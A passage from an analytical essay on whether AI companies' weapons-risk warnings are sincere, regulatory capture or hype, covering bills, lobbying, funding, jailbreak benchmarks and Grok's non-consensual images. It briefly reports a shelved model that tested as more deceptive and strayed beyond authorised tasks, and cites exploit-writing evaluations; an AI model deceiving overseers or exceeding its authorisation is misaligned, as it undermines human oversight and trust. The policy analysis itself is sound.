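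$$\frac{10^{25}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3600} \approx 6.9 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. How much this would hurt a startup depends on which duties apply to it. In 2025 Anthropic proposed exempting smaller developers from a similar law and suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending.

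Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI safety, has estimated that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to training costs, according to a critic's paraphrase in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. If he is right, ordinary compliance costs can't protect leading AI companies much from competitors. A power to refuse or withdraw permission for a release could protect them far more.

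Size thresholds also do little to help a large open-weight developer. If a law requires a company to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, the company can't comply once people have downloaded the parameters, however rich it is. This is the best-supported part of the claim that the rules would burden rivals. It doesn't show that such a rule is a trick, because being unable to recall a model would also make its release dangerous if the model helped people build weapons.

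The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this problem. It counts help with CBRN or cyber weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. If a developer's open model is no more useful to an attacker than the ones people can already download, the developer would have a good argument that the model adds no such risk.

Chip controls differ because they directly restrict the Chinese companies behind several of the best open-weight models. Anthropic clearly gains if those companies fall behind. But Miller also thinks the controls pushed China to build a stronger chip industry of its own, and if so, the advantage may not last.

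### The bill Anthropic wrote

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarises the bill's central rule. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

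The weapons rationale both justifies regulation and limits it, because under the draft the government could block a model only for weapons-related harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

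Anthropic's draft bill made people who worry about AI furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the court to consider the harm to the developer of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

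Hashim read the draft as business interests winning over safety, though he credited its provisions on company security. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who follows AI policy closely, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said the thresholds came from California law, the draft preserved state liability law, and a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws. The concern about abuse had some basis, since the government had forced Anthropic to shut down two models that June. Mowshowitz accepted that abuse was possible but still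 thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

Sacks thought the bill would cover too many companies, while the safety advocates thought it would require too little of any of them. If evaluators compete to be cheap and undemanding, their audits won't ruin a startup, so the draft would be a poor way to hurt smaller rivals. The draft is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted protection from its own regulators. That is also regulatory capture in the ordinary sense, and the draft is probably the critics' strongest evidence.

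The draft is weak evidence of why Anthropic began warning of weapons in 2023, because the company wrote it three years later, after a damaging fight with the government. Ahmadzai suspects that companies want to escape blame, but the draft fits that suspicion less well if people could still sue under state law, as Cimino says.

### What research on lobbying finds

Research also suggests that AI lobbying is more likely to produce weak rules than rules that keep rivals out. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers think about, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the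 expense of others.

Those interviews recorded opinions and didn't measure influence. But the findings on agenda-setting are relevant to the weapons rationale, because a company can benefit from making weapons the main topic even if the eventual law is strict. According to a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, safety regulation is particularly easy for powerful incumbents to exploit. This argument is a good reason to examine each bill closely, but it doesn't show that incumbents have exploited safety regulation.

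The spending doesn't suggest a campaign by the companies that warn the loudest. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, compared with about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes strict state rules. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These sums are a poor guide to influence, but they make it hard to argue that the supporters of regulation outspent everyone else.

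### Who paid for the policy research

Another accusation concerns donors rather than companies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported much of the early research on AI and biological weapons. The forum writer who traced the weak citations in 2023 found that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations involved. He argued that the foundation was either supervising research badly or paying for propaganda.

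That autumn, Politico reported that the foundation had also paid for AI policy fellows working in Congress. The foundation had given RAND more than $15 million in 2023, the year RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. It also had connections to the companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

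These connections are close enough to justify some suspicion of the early policy papers. There is less evidence that the money determined results, because the foundation's grantees have also published reassuring findings. RAND published its null result in January 2024, soon after receiving those grants. The foundation has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, whose later survey found that forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk after the laboratory trial.

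Defenders say that people who take a danger seriously will pay for research on it, and that few others were offering. One commenter on the forum thought it fair to make strong statements before anyone had time to study the issue, but wanted people to revisit those statements as it gained political attention. That seems right. Even a dominant donor that doesn't interfere with results affects which questions researchers study and who builds a career in the field, and therefore which experts are available to advise governments.

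Commercial advantage is a weaker objection to donors than to companies, because a foundation doesn't sell a chatbot and gains little from burdening Anthropic's rivals, apart from any stake its funders hold. The more plausible worry is that a group of people who already agreed with each other funded, wrote and cited the same work.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the corporate explanations for the warnings clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are equally worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

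For the first, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also lists people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

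His second argument relies heavily on Amodei, who in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, while at OpenAI, Amodei said he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate.

This is persuasive evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fear of AI to help Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about the weapons rationale, because nearly everything Alexander cites concerns extinction or loss of control. Amodei could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still talk to senators about bioweapons because they are easier to imagine. Nothing he said in 2013 rules this out, and it would still be positioning, since he would be choosing the reason for its effect on the audience.

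Outside concern about weapons in particular is better documented. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, researchers at a small drug-discovery company reported that their AI had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, some of them known nerve agents. The companies didn't invent the worry, though they may have made it more prominent.

A company may misuse concern about AI even if people outside the company share that concern. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called its mission hypocritical because it benefits from framing safety as a problem. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) says that the Center, which has warned about AI for years, signed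 a statement in November 2026 accusing Anthropic of a reckless attempt to consolidate power.

### What the warnings cost Anthropic

Events in 2026 gave some support to Alexander's third argument. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it acted on fears about jailbreaks that Anthropic had done a lot to publicise. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said the company had written "the legal predicate" for the order. The anonymous biologist in Cremieux also thought Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself.

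Anthropic had asked for a law letting the government block unsafe models, but complained that this order followed no fair or transparent process. The order's legal basis was also strange. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, then applied it to nearly all foreigners. It was also doubtful that letting someone type questions into a chatbot counts as exporting it.

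Some of Anthropic's trouble came from a dispute with the Pentagon rather than from its warnings. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment for that dispute.

The Federal Trade Commission's later inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is also less relevant than it looks, because it isn't a penalty for warning about weapons. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safeguards, safety incidents and privacy, so the inquiry may test the companies' claims about their filters.

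Chatbot subscribers, not the government, filed the September antitrust suit. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed to restrict competition by publicly supporting a slowdown. The accusation concerns the pace of development and has little to do with jailbreaks. Of the three, only the export order followed fairly directly from the weapons rationale.

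Anthropic also told prospective investors in its stock market filing that its political advocacy could provoke a backlash, and that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. Lansing quotes both passages, but they deserve little weight, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings and none would describe its safety advocacy as a plan to hold back rivals.

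The losses don't prove that Anthropic had no strategy, since strategies often fail. The critique should be judged by what Anthropic could have expected when it gave the warnings. In 2023 the White House was collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, and a firm known for taking weapons risks seriously could reasonably have hoped for influence. Even the export order had an upside. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic afterwards began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, and hoped it would become the basis for industry-wide rules. If it does, some of the largest companies will have written the standard that their smaller competitors have to meet.

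Anthropic's behaviour after October 2025 is better evidence of sincerity than the losses themselves. By then Sacks had publicly attacked the company, and the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A company that only wanted favourable treatment from that administration would probably have talked about something else. Anthropic kept warning about weapons and asked for mandatory testing the day after it launched Fable 5. It may have been counting on a friendlier Congress later, or on customers who liked the message, but it took a risk it could have avoided.

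### How much of the charge survives

The claim that leading companies warned of weapons in order to burden their rivals doesn't fit the record well. OpenAI and Meta kept citing the danger while opposing strict rules, and most of the laws and bills spared small developers. The evidence that Anthropic was sincere is fairly good. Andreessen treated the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in regulation, and the "bootleggers", who profit from it, as different people, but his account fits Anthropic only if one company can be both.

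The more modest charge is that Anthropic believes the danger is real but uses it to seek rules that suit the company, and the leaked draft supports this. The same belief could have led Anthropic to back a licensing system for evaluators or a lower bar for blocking a model, but it chose terms that would have made its own models harder to stop.

It is more practical to judge each provision separately than to settle what Amodei really thinks. A duty to report serious incidents that applies only above a high revenue threshold does little for incumbents and could reveal whether the danger is real. Letting developers hire evaluators who certify themselves mostly helps the developers. Strict rules also have supporters who don't sell chatbots. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks, partly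 because it would license the organisations that check developers' work.

The act's heaviest duties would fall on the largest developers and spare most of their rivals, so a company using safety rules to hold back competitors would have little reason to want them. If Anthropic's rewritten bill moved towards those terms, that would be better evidence of the company's motives than more writing about the danger.

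## The hype critique: danger as advertising

A company that warns about weapons for publicity only needs people to listen, without the cooperation from legislators that it would need to win favourable laws. According to the hype critique, such a warning may advertise a model's power better than a boast because it sounds like a confession.

Most products couldn't be advertised as dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks AI companies' warnings are just as absurd. But unlike a truck's tendency to catch fire, a model's ability to break into computer networks is also a skill that security companies will pay for. The hype critique depends on the same ability making a model both dangerous and useful.

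### GPT-2 and the first accusations

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam, but didn't mention weapons. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and accepted that some other researchers could build the same thing.

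François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar complained in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub that OpenAI was spreading fear and exaggerating how new its work was. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) explained the theory behind such complaints, which was that OpenAI knew journalists would give a dangerous model more coverage. It pointed out that the company had let journalists use the model while withholding it from everyone else. But people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 wasn't especially risky, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

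Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, took the danger seriously but could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that copying it would take at least a couple of months and cost about $100,000. Withholding the model would therefore give people some time to prepare, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government from running a disinformation campaign, the use he feared most. In August 2019, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing.

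OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three largest.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI said the small final increase made it more willing to release the full model. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

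The hype critique explains the February announcement better than it explains what followed. The announcement had already made headlines, so if OpenAI wanted only publicity, it had little reason to study the risks for nine months and then publish fairly reassuring results. But OpenAI gave up little by holding the model back, since GPT-2 wasn't a product. It also had a use for publicity. In March it set up a company that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

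Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those who signed the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, so they helped withhold a model four years before either OpenAI or Anthropic made weapons a main reason for safeguards. A critic could say that they learned then how much attention a withheld model attracts. But according to Alexander, Amodei also kept insisting inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release, and those private arguments brought no publicity.

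### What "criti-hype" meant

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were academics and journalists who believed companies' inflated claims but called the results frightening instead of wonderful. A Vice podcast featuring Vinsel extended the idea to people who predict disaster while selling something, and by 2026 writers were applying the word to AI companies' own warnings.

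The newer use is a more serious accusation because a company knows its own product and profits from the exaggeration, while an outside critic who repeats hype may just be gullible.

### The "sales pitch" commentary of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon had written that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning could be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intended it to. He argued that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

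Richard Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argued that the fear justifies the investment, because conscientious people supposedly have to build the technology before someone worse does. Marx wrote more bluntly in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that disaster stories "generate press and impress potential investors".

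These writers were attacking predictions of extinction, and much of their criticism doesn't apply to weapons. Seymour's main technical objection is that a language model has no goals of its own. That matters to the fear that a model will turn on people, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent already has a goal.

Some of the harshest critics accept the danger from weapons. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, dismisses fears of extinction but expects people to use AI for villainy, such as developing bioweapons or attacking a power grid. He calls the alarm about automated hacking "broadly authentic". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, tells readers not to believe the criti-hype but counts bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure among the serious risks. However, he has rogue AI in mind rather than human attackers.

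Newport's argument is also weaker when applied to weapons warnings. He says a company that believes its warnings should stop building the technology, and one that doesn't believe them should stop frightening people. But when the danger comes from a small number of users, a company can believe its warnings and still sell the product with controls, as chemical suppliers do. That position is consistent if the controls work.

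The commercial incentive also applies to warnings about weapons, and in one respect the critique fits them better than it fits warnings about loss of control, because the ability to write exploits shows that a model is capable, whereas ignoring instructions is a defect. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports a disagreement among TechCrunch's editors. Kirsten Korosec thought that stories of misbehaving models might show off what the models can do, even if nobody planned it. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like packaged publicity, because they gave the impression that companies didn't fully understand how their models behaved.

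### Timing, vagueness and cost

If the warnings were mainly advertising, companies would probably issue them around launches and fundraising, keep them too vague to check, and avoid acting on them when doing so was expensive.

The timing of AI companies' warnings often fits the critique. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed for stock market listings within the same fortnight in June 2026. Anthropic published its first safety framework, which covered weapons, on 19 September 2023. Six days later, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in the company.

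Coincidences like these are common, however. If a company has ten launches and funding announcements a year, at random times, the chance that any given day falls within a week of at least one of them is

$$1-\left(\frac{350}{365}\right)^{10} \approx 34\%$$

With two such companies, it rises to 57%. Many weapons warnings also accompany launches because the safety frameworks require developers to assess a model before releasing it. Timing would be better evidence of advertising if companies gave no warnings when they had nothing to sell or when a warning would hurt a sale.

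The charge of vagueness is stronger against the extinction warnings than against the weapons claims. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, noted that Hubinger's "more than 10%" came with no calculation that anyone could check. Researchers can at least partly test claims about weapons. AISI's cyber tests largely confirmed the abilities that developers had described, and OpenAI published its own null result for GPT-4. Anthropic's biological claims are harder to check, so the charge is stronger against them than against the other weapons claims.

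Withholding a model is an ambiguous signal, even though it looks like the clearest costly action, because scarcity is also a sales technique. The cost also depends on how much the company could have sold. Anthropic may have lost little revenue by keeping Mythos Preview from the public if, as the Financial Times reported, it lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a comparison from outside the weapons debate. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the planned October release because the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Hype is a poor explanation for the decision, because no company would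 advertise an assistant that way. But OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want such an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was short.

Weapons filters are a better test of sincerity than either case. Nearly everyone they block is an honest customer who would prefer an answer, and the filters keep costing money and annoying biologists long after the publicity has faded. Anthropic's later pause on new releases was potentially even more expensive. Neither company has said how many sales it lost to its filters, so outsiders can't tell how much it sacrificed. But a company that wanted only publicity could have issued the same warnings and built much weaker filters.

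### Whether danger sells

A frightening claim can raise a company's value if investors' added confidence in the technology outweighs their added worry about the consequences. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that a company's technology will transform the economy, and a 5% chance that a ban or disaster would then wipe out the profits. If a warning raises the first estimate to 25%, the company is worth more to them as long as their estimate of the second stays below 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a warning could raise a company's value even if everyone believed it.

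Anthropic's stock market listing is the most visible evidence for the hype critique. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the prospectus contained about 90 pages of risks, including the possibility that someone making a chemical or biological weapon could get "meaningful assistance" from Anthropic's strongest models. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each on 19 November, and the price closed 17% higher that day.

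The sale shows that the warnings didn't deter enough investors to spoil it, but it doesn't show that they attracted any. A first-day rise of 17% is close to the long-run average for US listings. Investors had also heard such warnings from Anthropic for years, and they could judge the company by its revenue and products. The law requires companies to disclose serious risks, so the warnings in the prospectus aren't evidence of a marketing choice either.

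Since Anthropic's listing, researchers have been able to compare its share price before and after each warning. The shares rose when Anthropic announced the pause on releases, but that is one event, and the same essay announced a delay in training. Investors may have been reacting to either decision or to something else.

There is less evidence about customers, and it suggests that danger is not a selling point for them. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Companies choose those messages carefully and pay to broadcast them. If danger sells AI, it probably works better on investors and journalists than on ordinary buyers. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because security teams can use the same capability that worries everyone else. A biology warning is a worse advertisement, because the accompanying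 filters block the scientists most likely to want the capability.

The warnings also create enemies. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and David Sacks demanded that Anthropic's listing wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Amodei about the risks to financial markets. None of them stopped the sale, but a marketing department probably would not have wanted their attention.

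### Overselling a real ability

A company's reason for making models hard to jailbreak can be true even if the company exaggerates. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a copy of part of the Firefox browser that lacked some of its usual defences, and the model built a complete exploit in 72% of attempts. Nearly all of those successes used the same two flaws, and without them the rate fell to 4.4%. Quoting only the 72% makes the model sound far more versatile than it was. Even at the lower rate, the model could write exploits, which might justify a safeguard.

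Readers should therefore judge a weapons warning by whether it still justifies the safeguard once the exaggeration is removed. A good deal of the warning remained for Mythos Preview, but very little did for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full after looking into the risks.

Exaggeration does harm even when the danger is real. Jones complains that when a new "catastrophe" arrives, he can't tell whether it is real or whether a company is about to sell shares. Readers who share his doubt may ignore an accurate warning about weapons, so a company that sincerely fears such weapons has a particularly good reason not to exaggerate the danger.

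## Whether weapons work displaced work on present-day harms

Critics say that warnings about weapons distract from harm AI already causes. People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, run scams, harass people and spread propaganda. State attorneys general also allege that chatbots have helped users towards suicide or violence.

The complaint that weapons work displaced work on present-day harms combines three independent claims. Talk of weapons may reduce public attention to those harms, research on them, or law enforcement and product safeguards against them. Each claim depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, because a harm can be badly neglected for reasons unrelated to weapons.

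The two kinds of harm also overlap. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from near-term risks such as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. Criminals already use chatbots for hacking, so the displacement claim is mainly about biological and chemical weapons.

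### Public attention

Alexander describes, and rejects, the claim that newspaper coverage of extinction takes space away from topics like plagiarism and water use. Bode believes something close to that claim. He complained that a week of coverage of one Anthropic researcher's resignation hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation, and that the coverage overshadowed the failure of the regulators who are supposed to protect the public.

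*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such stories affect readers. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

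The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently change how people rated immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that difference, so a drop as big as the one in the second experiment is unlikely.

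People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk had the least.

These studies make it hard to argue that frightening stories stop ordinary readers from caring about deepfakes or bias. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because the headlines concerned existential threats in general. They also tested a single reading, whereas the public has been hearing these warnings for years. And a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but front-page space and Senate hearings are limited. Hoes herself was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that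 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect of such warnings on political agendas, funding and regulators an open question.

Researchers could test for displacement by counting news stories, hearings and bills over several years and checking whether those about sexual images or fraud became rarer when those about weapons became more common. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

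### What researchers publish

There is better evidence that companies neglect research on present harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. It searched their titles and abstracts for risky uses and behaviour, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' mentioned any of them.

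The gap was wider for misinformation, a category that included phishing and spam. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted eight company papers and 53 university papers on it, about 0.5% of the companies' output and 1.5% of the universities'. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first, but their figures can't separate the effects of the two. Commercial incentives might be enough on their own, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product hurts customers. The study has no category for weapons and leaves out system cards, where companies report many of their weapons tests, so it can't show whether work on weapons grew as other work shrank.

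*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers more papers and sorts them more finely. Silva used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Papers on safety, defined as misuse, misalignment and loss of control in highly capable systems, rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total.

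Research on ethics nearly quadrupled in number and kept its share while research on safety grew. It may still have grown less than it would have if safety had been less fashionable. By 2025, safety accounted for 6.4% of papers at the technical conferences, compared with 4.2% for ethics.

Weapons research is very unlikely to have displaced ethics papers at these conferences. Of 2,182 safety papers, 761 were mainly about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 422 about red teaming, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities and one about biological risk. These counts understate weapons research, because each paper is counted under only one main topic, and a red-teaming paper may include requests about weapons. Much of the weapons research also appears in company reports rather than at conferences. Still, if anything displaced ethics papers at these conferences, it was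 general technical work on language models.

Silva's results support a different complaint about jailbreak research, that most abstracts describe what the model did but not who would be harmed. Only 22% of the red-teaming abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that defining safety as the prevention of catastrophes could automatically lower the priority of projects on present harms and lead politicians to stop consulting the experts who understand those harms. This is a good argument against the definition, but it doesn't show that either effect has occurred.

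### What jailbreak benchmarks test

Researchers usually measure jailbreak robustness with standard sets of harmful requests, so the requests in these sets affect which failures developers notice. If the weapons rationale had dominated the field, most of those requests should be about weapons.

Benchmarks mostly don't show weapons work displacing work on present-day harms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 24 requests for each of eleven hazards, including "indiscriminate weapons", child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and sex-related crimes. BELLS, a benchmark for misuse filters described in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), also has eleven categories, with separate ones for CBRN, harassment, fraud, disinformation and sexual content.

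An older set, AdvBench, is much narrower. According to *LJ-Bench* (2026), AdvBench covers five types of crime and contains over 20 questions about bombs, some nearly identical. This repetition looks more like careless design than a deliberate focus on mass-casualty weapons. *LJ-Bench*, which is based on American criminal law, also lists several kinds of illegal activity that every earlier benchmark missed.

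The wording of the requests matters as well as the category, because a benchmark can have a fraud category and still miss the frauds that people in Nairobi or Lagos face. *TukaBench* (2026) includes 343 requests written for African settings, on topics such as mobile-money scams and mob justice. Physical harm and fraud made up 59% of these requests.

The academic benchmarks therefore give little support to the displacement claim, though the companies' most demanding tests give it more. Anthropic's 2025 public contest to break its new filters used only questions about chemical weapons, and nobody appears to have run a contest on that scale for harassment or fraud. The MLCommons benchmark tests only text, so it can't detect whether a model will undress people in photographs.

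### Thresholds and usage policies

The companies' written commitments are the clearest sign that they treat weapons differently. A safety framework commits a company to having safeguards ready before a release, whereas a usage policy prohibits certain uses and lets the company close the accounts of users who violate it. Companies may also train models to refuse prohibited requests, but the usage policy doesn't set a standard those refusals must meet before launch.

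| Harm | Threshold in a safety framework | Usual place otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and serious cyberattacks | All the leading developers' frameworks | Also in usage policies |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Google DeepMind since 2025; OpenAI until 2025 | Usage policies |
| Discrimination | NVIDIA and Cohere | Usage policies |
| Fraud, harassment, sexual images, self-harm | Generally none | Usage policies |

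Silva identified the two companies in the third row as exceptions. Under NVIDIA's framework, an independent ethics committee reviews cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale," and Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary use.

There is a respectable reason for the difference. A threshold is useful for an ability that models don't have yet, because it sets the point at which the company will act. Image models can already make a convincing nude of a real person, so the company has no need to wait for a threshold before acting. Criminal law also forbids some of the worst present harms, including sexual images of children.

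That explains why the companies didn't write thresholds for these harms, but not why they made no equally firm promise. A company could promise not to release an image tool until outside testers had tried and failed to make it undress people. A company can rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion, but having one makes it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise.

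### Grok's sexual images

The best-documented failure of safeguards against a present harm involves Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In December 2025 its developer, xAI (now part of SpaceX), gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people quickly found that they could ask Grok to undress someone in a photograph. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images made without consent, mainly of women and girls. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse images.

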